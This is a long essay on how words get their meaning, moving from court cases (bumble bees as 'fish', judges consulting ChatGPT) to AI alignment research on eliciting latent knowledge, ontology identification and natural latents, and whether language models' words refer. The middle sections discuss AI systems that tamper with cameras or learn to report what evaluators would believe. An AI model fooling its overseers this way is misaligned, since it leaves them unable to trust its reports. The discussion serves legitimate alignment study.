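Sometimes legislators define a word themselves, so courts don't have to choose between its ordinary and scientific meanings. The result can look absurd, as it did in the California Court of Appeal's *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022). The state's Endangered Species Act protects native birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but doesn't mention insects. In 2018 three conservation groups asked the Fish and Game Commission to list four species of bumble bee as endangered. The Commission accepted the bees as candidates the next year, and associations of almond growers and other farmers sued.

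The Commission's argument was short:

1. The general definitions in the Fish and Game Code count any wild fish, mollusc, crustacean, invertebrate or amphibian as a "fish".
2. Those definitions apply throughout the code, which includes the Act, unless the context requires otherwise.
3. A bumble bee is an invertebrate.
4. So the Commission may list a bumble bee as a fish.

The trial judge accepted the definition but took "invertebrate" to mean creatures connected with the sea. When legislators added the word in 1969, state officials had explained that it would let the Commission regulate the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms. The Court of Appeal conceded that people commonly understand "fish" to mean aquatic animals, and that the definition was ambiguous. Its main evidence for the wider reading was the Commission's 1980 listing of the Trinity bristle snail,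 which lives on land and could qualify only as a mollusc, and therefore as a "fish". Legislators kept the animals already on the list when they passed the present Act in 1984, so they approved at least one "fish" that lived on land. The court also had a duty to read conservation laws liberally, which favoured the bees.

The farmers had good evidence too. Legislators removed the word "invertebrates" from an early draft of the 1984 Act, and a Senate committee's analysis stated that the bill excluded all invertebrates. In 1998 the state's Attorney General concluded that insects weren't eligible. The Act also lists amphibians separately, which is redundant if "fish" already includes them. The court replied that the wildlife department had told legislators the general definition already covered invertebrates. It held that the committee had been mistaken and that the Attorney General had overlooked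 the snail. The snail shows that a "fish" needn't live in water. It is weaker evidence that legislators meant to include insects, although the department had told them it considered butterflies eligible.

California's Supreme Court declined to review the case. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye wrote that the denial did not endorse the decision, and predicted that some people would still take it as a ruling that bumble bees are fish. She added that a law can give a word a meaning that applies only in that law, and that the legislature could amend this one.

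Nobody in the case was confused about zoology. The definition stipulates what "fish" covers, as the astronomers' vote did for "planet", though it governs only one code. But even a stipulation relies on other words. The definition of "fish" includes wild fish, and there the word must keep its usual meaning or the definition would be circular. The farmers and the Commission argued over "invertebrate", which the court read as broadly as a zoologist would. So expert usage of "invertebrate", rather than of "fish", helped to decide the case.

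### Purpose and audience

These cases suggest that a word in a rule should follow the usage of the community the rule addresses, so far as this serves the rule's purpose. A tariff on food addresses importers and customs officers, so it makes sense to start with the language of the market. A law against contaminated oil addresses people who buy and sell oil. An answerer can apply the same principle to questions. An importer who asks whether tomatoes are vegetables needs the tariff's classification, and a pupil revising for a botany exam needs to know that they are fruits.

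However, the principle describes the results better than the judges' reasoning. Gray never mentioned the tariff's purpose. If Congress taxed vegetables to protect American market gardeners, tomatoes belonged with vegetables because those gardeners grew them. If it let in fruit free to keep fresh food cheap, there was as much reason to let in tomatoes free as oranges. Someone has to settle the purpose before using it to choose a meaning, and the two sides in a lawsuit will rarely agree on it.

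A rule may also have more than one audience. *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024) argues that a document's nature and the interpretive rules applied to it are better evidence of its language than its audience is. The US Constitution addressed both the lay public, who elected the representatives who ratified it, and the officials who had to enforce it. The public needed only a general understanding, while the officials needed the precision of legal language. The Endangered Species Act similarly has to guide both the Commission and a farmer about to spray an orchard. The farmer could read the list of protected groups carefully and not realize that it included bees.

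Courts have rules for cases where a word's meaning remains in doubt. California's judges read conservation laws generously. Judges commonly read an unclear insurance policy against the company that wrote it, and an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. These rules determine which side unclear wording counts against, so a judge can use them to decide a case without finding out what the word means.

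### When lay readers expect a technical meaning

Many American judges argue that the words of a law should be given their ordinary meaning because that is how ordinary people will understand them. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested that assumption in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*. Some legal terms, such as "habeas corpus", have no everyday use. Others, such as "intent", "reasonable" and "tribunal", have both an everyday and a legal sense, and it is not obvious which one a lay reader will expect in a law.

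*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* reports five studies with a total of 4,365 participants. Participants believed that legal experts know what legal words mean, and they deferred to the experts' interpretations. Another study found that people may defer in this way and still be competent with the words. The meaning people expected a term to have depended on whether it appeared in a law and whether it was an ordinary or a legal term. They often took laws to communicate legal meanings.

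This complicates the appeal to a rule's audience. If lay readers of a law leave its terms to lawyers, as Putnam left "elm" to people who know trees, then a judge who wants to be faithful to lay readers should sometimes follow the lawyers. Putnam's division of linguistic labour would then be part of how ordinary people understand the law. But the findings concern deference to legal experts. They don't show that a reader of the tariff would have deferred to botanists about "fruit", or that a Californian would expect "fish" to have a special meaning in the statute. A reader may also know that "tribunal" has a legal sense without knowing what it is, in which case she knows to ask a lawyer but doesn't yet know what the law requires of her.

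Judges who agree on the method can still disagree about which words are technical. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted a law against exceeding authorised access to a computer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for the majority, treated "access" as a technical term. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, preferred its ordinary meaning and reached the opposite result. Tobia and colleagues examined more than 500 Supreme Court opinions that cited a legal dictionary and found that judges regularly relied on technical definitions even when they claimed to be looking for ordinary meaning.

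### Asking a language model about "landscaping"

If judges can't rely on their own sense of a word, they might want a better way to find out how people use it. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested one in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a client, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap. After someone was injured on it, he wanted his insurer to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping", and the two sides argued over whether this job fell within the word's ordinary meaning.

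The court decided for the insurer on another ground. Snell had stated in his policy application that he did no construction of recreational or playground equipment (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the word "landscaping". While working on the case, he had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and its answer was that it could be. He proposed that lawyers and judges consider whether and how language models might help interpret legal texts (passage reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*, 2024). His main reason was that the models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so their answers might reflect how people ordinarily use words.

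*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested that reasoning by comparing models' answers with people's answers to similar questions of legal interpretation. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with human judgements, which means that a model is somewhat more likely to apply a word where people do, with many exceptions. That might be enough to describe a thousand cases roughly, but a judge deciding a single case can't tell from the model's answer whether it is one of the exceptions. *Prompting from the bench* concludes that the match isn't good enough for decisions that may affect people's liberty or civil rights.

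A defender can reply that no method matches people's judgements perfectly, because people disagree with one another, and that models should be compared with the dictionaries and private intuitions that judges already use. This is reasonable, but it requires testing all three against the same human answers, since flaws in dictionaries don't by themselves show that models do better. Newsom himself offered models only as one source among several, and acknowledged that they can invent things and that people might try to manipulate their answers.

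Newsom returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) discusses both opinions. The question in *Deleon* was whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him. A dictionary defines the two words separately, and Newsom thought a model might be more helpful with the whole phrase. The jurors in the whale case had faced the same difficulty with "fish oil". Newsom asked three models the same question ten times each. The answers varied in wording and length but had a common core, and he argued that some variation is to be expected because people's answers would vary too.

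Repeating a question measures how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the wording. Dependence on wording is the more serious worry in a lawsuit, because each side will choose the wording that suits it. "Is installing a trampoline landscaping?" may well get a different answer from "Would most people call a man who installs trampolines a landscaper?", and neither is exactly the question the policy raised. The psychologists who studied "water" had the same problem with human participants, but they could at least see how many people gave each answer. When a model answers yes thirty times, a judge can't infer that thirty people would agree, because all thirty answers come from systems trained on much the same writing.

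Researchers can also ask people directly. In a preregistered experiment, Martinez tested whether readers agree with courts that call a meaning plain by having 2,373 lawyers, as well as ordinary readers, judge legal language. An experiment that large is practical for a question that comes up in many cases, but hardly for a single dispute about a trampoline. In a small dispute, a model is attractive mainly because it is quick and cheap.

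A survey or a model may not give a word's meaning at the relevant date. In the tomato case, one witness addressed this by testifying that "fruit" and "vegetable" still had the same meaning in the trade as in March 1883, when the tariff became law. A model trained mostly on recent writing may give today's meaning for a much older contract or statute. Insurers can also test a draft policy on the models that judges might consult and keep the wording that produces the answer they prefer, which policyholders rarely get the chance to do.

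A landscaper who asks an AI system whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping probably wants to know whether he is insured for the job. Snell could not have learned that from a good account of how most people use the word, because his claim failed because of what he had written in his application. The system should tell the landscaper to check what he told the insurer about his work and to get the company's answer in writing before he starts the job.

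## The diamond in the vault: an AI that knows more than the asker

The landscaper can check an AI's answer by writing to his insurer. An asker is worse off when only the AI knows the answer and its reasoning is too complicated to follow. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems act as people intend.

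A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to keep out thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes some footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anybody to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would look just as good.

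To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow keep track of such a trick, so the owner would like to ask it, "Is the diamond still there?" Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, but this does not ensure that it stays honest in harder ones, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into the owner's terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when a trick is good enough to fool people.

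### Two formulas

Christiano has expressed the difference in symbols. He gives a person's world model four parts, W = (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is a set of *trajectories*, each of which is a possible history in the person's own terms, such as "the diamond stayed on its pedestal all night".
- P gives the probability of each trajectory.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O gives the observation that each trajectory would produce.

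The AI's model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The possible observations are the same, but the AI's trajectories may describe atoms, or patterns for which nobody has a word. A map c takes each trajectory in S′ to the trajectory in S that it amounts to. Finally, a function called Answer takes a question q and a set of probabilities over the person's trajectories, and gives a reply in ordinary language. For an observation ω, the two ways of answering are:

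- HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))
- IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The expression P(s | O(s) = ω) gives the person's probabilities after she rules out every trajectory that wouldn't have produced ω. The human simulator computes the first formula, and the direct translator computes the second. In the second, the AI rules out trajectories in its own model, and c then maps the resulting probabilities onto the person's trajectories.

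Suppose that ω consists of a night's video, which shows a stone on the pedestal throughout, and a log of the commands the AI sent to the machinery. The owner can't interpret the log. Out of 1,000 nights, he would expect the diamond to stay put on 891, a thief to leave the pedestal empty on 100, and a thief to leave a perfect substitute on 9. The video rules out the 100 nights with an empty pedestal. The diamond is there on 891 of the remaining 900, so HumanAnswer gives a 99 per cent probability that the diamond is still there.

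In the AI's model, the same log is a sign that a mechanical arm exchanged the stone. Of every 1,000 nights that would produce this video and log, 950 end with a substitute on the pedestal. The map c takes those 950 to the owner's trajectory "somebody left a substitute" and the other 50 to "the diamond stayed put". IntendedAnswer therefore gives a 5 per cent probability that the diamond is there. The human simulator answers "almost certainly" and the direct translator answers "probably not", although both have access to the same predictor.

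The formulas separate the asker's beliefs from the asker's concepts. Both give answers in terms of S, the owner's way of dividing up the possibilities, but only HumanAnswer relies on P, his opinion of how likely each possibility is. A sensible asker-based reading keeps his concepts and corrects his beliefs, as it did with Oscar's bottle from Twin Earth.

But the second formula doesn't define c, which has to specify, for each of the AI's trajectories, whether the owner's diamond is still there. c could be based on the owner's description of a diamond, the jewellery trade's usage or the nature of the stone, so choosing c means choosing between the asker-based, expert-based and world-based readings.

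### Why good marks don't guarantee honesty

Even with a suitable c, training might produce the human simulator. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator fits those answers better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes. If they make none, the trainers might try to favour the direct translator by penalising complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking. Christiano and colleagues reply that the size of that model is fixed, whereas c may grow without obvious limit as the AI's model becomes larger and less like ours. A reporter counting the people in a room has to do more work if the predictor represents molecules than if it represents solid bodies, and more still if it represents fields.

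*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it receives in training. One diagram represents the real environment and another the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct in the real environment, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. An agent with false beliefs can therefore be honest without being truthful.

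Under suitable conditions, a capable enough agent with enough information gives the same answers whether it is honest or truthful. Trainers might therefore try to produce honesty by rewarding true answers, but they can reward only answers that an evaluator believes are true. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's opinion. The two give different answers only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

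Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that remains optimal by the training score when circumstances change will simulate the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

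The second "impossibility" result shows only that such training is not guaranteed to produce an honest agent, though it could still do so often. The result also applies only to methods that select agents by their behaviour, so a method that examined an agent's internal workings might avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on such methods.

They also assume that the developers and the agent have the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. In Christiano's terms, this makes c unnecessary. They acknowledge this limit and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that doesn't map to anything in the agent's model.

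### Three swaps

Suppose the reporter is honest and the AI has identified the stone on the pedestal. The right answer may still depend on c. We can test this with three substitutes that look the same as the diamond on camera.

The first is moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon that jewellers sell as an alternative to diamond. If the owner's concept covered anything clear, hard and sparkling, c would have to count moissanite as a diamond. But most owners who learned what it was would say somebody had robbed them. Moissanite is to diamond what XYZ was to water. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In moissanite, each carbon atom is bonded to four silicon atoms instead, so it contains no diamond.

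The second substitute is a laboratory-grown diamond, which passes the test of atomic bonds. The expert-based reading now depends on which experts we follow. In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission removed the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond, so laboratory-grown stones can meet it, though the commission still expects sellers to disclose their origin. ISO 18323, an international standard from 2015, reserves the unqualified word "diamond" for natural stones. Chemists at both bodies could agree about every atom in the stone, so the disagreement is over what buyers should be able to assume when they hear the word.

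The third is another mined diamond with the same weight, colour and cut. It meets every definition, but the answer to the owner's question is still no.

| Stone on the pedestal | Passes the test of atomic bonds? | Meets the US definition of 2018? | "Diamond" without qualification under ISO 18323? | The owner's stone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moissanite | No | No | No | No |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | Yes | Yes | No | No |
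| Another mined diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is the same for all three because the owner asked whether *the* diamond was *still* there. He was referring to one particular stone, much as a name refers to one particular person, and no definition of the kind "diamond" can identify it. A stone is his because of its history. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, in which somebody removes a chair at 7.05 and puts an identical one in its place. The chair looks the same at 7.06 because somebody chose the replacement to match, so it is plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

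The third swap also shows that c, as a function on the AI's trajectories, can't recover a difference that those trajectories leave out. If the AI's model recorded only how much of each material was in each place, two mined diamonds of the same size would be interchangeable in it, and a night with a swap might be the same trajectory as a night without one. This is unlikely in the SmartVault, where the AI has to represent the arm that makes the exchange. It is more likely in a system that learned only to predict stock levels in a warehouse.

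Not every asker will care about every difference. A bank that holds the diamond as security for a loan may not mind if it is swapped for a stone of equal value, but it would want to know if the new stone was laboratory-grown, because laboratory-grown diamonds sell for much less. A widow whose husband gave her the diamond would want to know about any swap.

### Questions with clear answers

In an appendix on what they call *narrow elicitation*, Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to cases where the question already means something to the asker and the answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. They think this may be enough for safety. If an AI's plan makes it a delicate question whether people are still alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and people can reject the plan without resolving the question.

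They still discuss a few borderline cases. Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but clearly nobody picked it from a strawberry plant. Here too, they look for what explains the thing's features. An asker who wants an ordinary strawberry can ask where it came from, and then where the plant came from, until she reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

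Their most surprising example is *miasma*, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. In it, an AI that knows about viruses answers people whose only explanation for outbreaks of disease is miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present. If a poisoner had obtained the guest list and made the same ten people ill, it should say that there was no miasma. They concede that the boundaries are fuzzy here.

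This treats "miasma" as a word for whatever causes outbreaks of that sort, so that people were wrong only about what miasma was. Putnam treated "water" the same way, but the approach suits "miasma" less well. We say that miasma, like phlogiston, never existed, not that it turned out to be viruses. An AI that said "yes, there was miasma" would help its askers predict who might fall ill next, but they might also keep airing the room and not wash their hands. It would do better to say that something passed between the guests, but that it wasn't bad air.

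The restriction to clear questions has itself met an objection. Some researchers have asked what would follow if an automatic method could find a suitable reporter for a yes-or-no question. They require two things of it. It must be *conservative*, which means that it never says "yes" when the true answer is "no". It must also be *helpful*, which means that it correctly says "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones that people labelled. Their argument then runs as follows:

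1. Start with the easy cases and use the method to find a reporter.
2. The reporter says "yes" in some new case, and because it is conservative, it is right.
3. Add the new case to the easy ones and use the method again.
4. If this can always continue until no cases are left, the combined reporters will answer every case correctly.

That would include cases so strange that people would have to revise their concepts before answering, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. For example, a surgical robot might turn a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its reversed chemistry couldn't use ordinary food. Someone who knew nothing about such chemistry might have asked only whether the dog would be healthy. Mirroring a diamond, however, would make no difference to its owner. A method that got both cases right would need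 information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds, but its training answers were supposed to concern plain matters of fact.

The argument doesn't prove that the method is impossible. One reply is that the cases were supposed to have objective answers, and it isn't so strange for the method to answer all of those. If we also include cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt, we already have reason to reject the assumption in step 4. Another reply is that c needn't cover every case. A reporter could say "unclear" for a stone that somebody has taken apart and rebuilt atom by atom, and an AI choosing between plans could prefer one that leaves the diamond untouched.

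This is a good reply for an AI that is still choosing a plan, since the AI can avoid the strange cases. It is less helpful to an owner whose vault already contains a laboratory-grown stone. The reporter also has to recognise which cases are unclear, and this can be hard. In the dog example, the dog's owner would have thought the question about its health was clear.

### When the AI's own model changes

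So far c has connected two fixed models, but an AI may revise its model as it learns. Arbital illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary AI that has unlimited computing power and whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Although diamond seems easy to define, the AI's programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even if they do, they may be unable to find the carbon atoms in the AI's model, which could be any computer program that predicts the AI's observations well. Overcoming both obstacles is the problem of *ontology identification*, where an "ontology" is the set of things that a model represents.

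Suppose the programmers know the chemistry of 1900 but no nuclear physics. They allow the AI to consider only universes made of simple, indivisible atoms, so that it can count the carbon atoms directly. The AI then sees results from experiments on atomic nuclei that no simple universe of this kind would produce. Its best remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer and ignore the stones around it.

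People would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and go on caring about the same stones. Arbital calls this adjustment *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a formula for it. Even the sensible adjustment doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons and decays slowly into nitrogen, so a diamond made of it wouldn't last. Someone who had never heard of neutrons can't have intended to include it or leave it out. Arbital suggests that the answer depends on what the AI or its makers value, which is close to LaPorte's view that scientists sometimes choose what a word will cover.

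A comment on the article objects that the problem comes from the example, because hardly anybody expects to build an AI by writing a definition of diamond into it. If an AI learned from experience what people mean by a word, it could use the same method to work out what it refers to under a new physical theory. This answers the worry about the imaginary computer, because people's use of "diamond" has always been tied to the stones around them. It doesn't settle whether to count carbon-14, because people had used the word for centuries without taking a position on it.

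### What a person's model points to

John Wentworth states the difficulty more generally in *The Pointers Problem*. Most of what people care about, such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, consists of *latent variables*, which people infer rather than observe directly. People also care how these things really are, so someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants more than to believe it. But a variable in a person's model of the world may be badly defined outside that model or correspond to nothing. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, for example, it is unclear what an AI should do for her.

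An AI that ignores the difference between the world and people's estimates of it can badly misjudge what people want. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give a low rank to the few worlds where they notice mass graves, and the AI concludes that they want massacres kept out of the news. Like the human simulator, it has learned what people would think when they have limited evidence.

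Wentworth argues that an AI may predict poorly if it relies on the person's model, but its own model may not define the things she cares about. He thinks we need to know which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

Kripke and Putnam would deny that the second half of the dilemma always holds. On their view, an owner with badly mistaken beliefs about diamonds can still ask about diamonds. But externalism can't help someone who cares about ghosts, because there are no ghosts for the word to refer to. It also doesn't give an AI a way to find which of the millions of numbers in its model track the owner's diamond.

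### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have proposed conditions under which two minds must have a variable in common, however differently they otherwise represent the world. They call a variable that meets the conditions a *natural latent*. For two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a variable Λ that summarises them, the conditions are:

- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
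- *Redundancy:* it is possible to work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose a loaded die is rolled 2,000 times, and let X₁ and X₂ be the first and second thousand rolls. You can estimate the die's bias almost exactly from either X₁ or X₂, and if you already know the bias, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

These conditions guarantee a translation. Suppose that the owner and the AI assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, that the owner's variable D satisfies redundancy, and that the AI's variable L satisfies mediation:

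1. Fix any value of L. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent of each other.
2. By redundancy, X₁ alone settles D, and so does X₂ alone.
3. So D, given L, is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value.
4. Each value of L therefore settles the value of D, which means that D is a function of L.

That function serves as c for this variable, even if the owner can't understand the rest of L. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each is a function of the other. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the theorem.

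Being made of diamond looks like a good candidate. A laboratory could establish it from either half of the stone, and it explains most of what the halves have in common. Any mind that could predict such stones' behavior well would have reason to represent it in some form. Where a stone came from may be another candidate, since conditions in a mine or a laboratory can leave traces throughout a crystal. In that case, the theorem would show that the AI could translate both "diamond" in the chemist's sense and "natural diamond" in the sense of ISO 18323, but not which of them the owner's word stands for. Like naturalness in Lewis's theory, the theorem narrows the candidates but doesn't always leave just one.

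It is harder to establish that the stone is the owner's, because half a stone doesn't show whom it belongs to. An engraved serial number, a photograph of its flaws and the vault footage might each show this on an ordinary night, but a skilful thief would make some of them misleading, so redundancy fails in exactly the case the owner is worried about.

The assumption of equal probabilities is also a serious limit. In the vault example, the AI can interpret the log and the owner can't, so they predict different observations. The theorem covers only minds that agree in their predictions, so it doesn't yet apply to an AI that knows more than the asker. It also proves that a function exists without showing how to find it inside a large neural network.

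*A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) describes big gaps in the existing work on natural latents, and criticizes both the stock of examples and how loosely people have connected the mathematics to them. This is fair, because dice and crystals are easy cases. It is much less clear what the two parts would be for "contract" or "arthritis", or whether minds with different senses and aims would need such variables at all.

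### What to tell the owner

Suppose the AI finds a laboratory-grown stone on the pedestal, and the owner asks whether the diamond is still there. It can reply, "No. Somebody has taken your stone and left a laboratory-grown diamond in its place." This answer is correct under both the Federal Trade Commission's definition of "diamond" and ISO's, so the AI doesn't have to choose between them. It still has to understand "your stone" and pick out the swap from a vast number of other changes in the room, such as the movement of dust.

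Sometimes the AI may have no words for what happened. Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer that something has happened that the asker can't understand, as long as the AI doesn't claim that the diamond looks the same because nobody has touched it. An owner who hears this while the AI is still choosing a plan can reject the plan, even if he never learns what would have happened to his diamond.

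## Language-model assistants: whose meaning they use now

An AI that tells the owner of the vault "Somebody has taken your stone" helps him only if its words mean what he takes them to mean. That AI is imaginary, but today's assistants run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. When an assistant tells a gardener "That tree is an elm", we naturally suppose that "elm" refers to elms, as it does when a forester uses it. If so, the sentence is true or false by the standard of public English, whatever the gardener thinks an elm is. But some philosophers and linguists deny that a model's words refer to anything. If they are right, the assistant's answers can't simply get their meaning from English.

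### Peano in the sand

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two appearances of the same sentence. At a picnic, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Gödel's, whereas the ants haven't said anything about anybody.

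Suppose Luke got the name "Peano" from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only real belief about Peano would then be true of Gödel instead. But his word would still refer to Peano, as in Kripke's story about Schmidt, because, unlike the ants' tracks, it comes from a chain of use that began with him.

Suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. A sceptic will say that the model has received only strings of symbols, and that nobody can work out what symbols stand for from their shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings, unlike the tracks in the sand, come from people who used them to refer. The strings have that history whether or not the model can discover it, and Luke can't trace the history of "Peano" either.

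They add the case of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If he learned to hold a conversation, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching anything. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human. When he writes "Get me out of here!", we have no doubt that he wants something and means what he writes.

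Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They count its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They also mention an earlier externalist view on which chatbots' words refer but those of bare language models don't. One reason for this distinction is that what a system represents may depend on what it is for. A program that only continues texts has to keep track of words, while one that advises patients has to keep track of their joints. Today's assistants seem to count as chatbots in this sense, because their developers further train them to give people useful answers.

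### Whether a model has to intend anything

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that Mandelkern and Linzen's quick argument that a model's words can refer leaves out Kripke's requirement that anyone who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. If each link in the chain of speakers depends on such an intention, a model can't join the chain merely by receiving text.

Mandelkern and Linzen had considered the point, and argue that a speaker needs at most an implicit intention to conform to the community's use of a name. Hardly anybody thinks "I shall use this name for whomever my community uses it for", and children refer to people without being able to say anything about reference. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against holding models to a standard that children don't meet.

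Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model can use a name to refer without the intention Kripke requires. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and he separates learning a name from using it afterwards. People mostly use names automatically, so for later uses it is enough that the speaker hasn't decided to use the name differently. When somebody first learns the name, however, something must connect his future use with other people's past use. Koch argues that training makes this connection for a model, as an intention does for a person, because developers build the model to use words as the training texts use them. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases such as a man who names his aardvark Napoleon, and a model built this way doesn't rename anything. Koch extends the argument to words such as "gold" and "elm", and to words for social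 kinds such as "money".

Koch admits that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, so his conclusion holds only for models built roughly as they are now. A more serious doubt is that training preserves patterns of words, which may not preserve what the words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a related point against a different defence of reference. They imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but have very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. They conclude that a model isn't sensitive to whether its text is intelligible.

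An externalist should expect this result, because the case is Twin Earth with models in place of Oscar and his counterpart. The example is a problem for anyone who looks for meaning in the model's internal numbers alone, but Koch does not take that approach.

Ostertag also objects to what he calls *naive externalism*, the view that a word's history is enough to determine its reference. A naive externalist can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not XYZ, since only H2O figures in the word's history here. But a naive externalist can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen, since oxygen was also present whenever people used the word in the presence of H2O.

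Appealing to experts doesn't easily settle what ordinary speakers mean by "water", because chemists use the word in different ways. They reserve it for pure H2O when they talk science, but a chemist who asks an assistant for more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature will accept something that is mostly H2O. A colleague studying isotopes would use the same word for something more specific. If ordinary speakers defer to chemists, a theory must explain how they defer to just the right uses, and a theory that mentions only the word's history can't explain this.

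This is the qua problem again. It is a good objection to the claim that reference depends only on history, but a weaker one to the claim that a model can borrow a reference that people have already fixed. The teacher who introduced "water" said she meant a liquid, which excludes oxygen at room temperature, and her pupils could borrow the word without repeating the lesson. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds. Cappelen and Deutsch used their example of an anarchist, who talked about his neighbours' baby while refusing to defer to anybody, to argue that the second does.

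### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions are needed for more than joining a chain. Their argument is short:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had intentions of the right kind.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So what they produce has no literal meaning.

For the first step, they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see what it is and will assume she is talking about the cricket bat, but she meant the animal, and most people would judge what she said false. So her intention fixes what "bat" meant, even though a more sensible interpretation was available.

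The same goes for "boot", which means footwear in Canada but may mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, and for "tall", which may mean tall for a five-year-old. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of letters could belong to indefinitely many possible languages. They don't require the speaker to think about any of this, since an intention may be implicit, as when Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

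Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar sentence, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", and hold that the words around "kiwi" can settle whether a model's output is about the fruit or the bird. That seems right for most of what an assistant produces. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but a sentence with no intention behind it could still have a meaning when the context leaves only one sensible reading.

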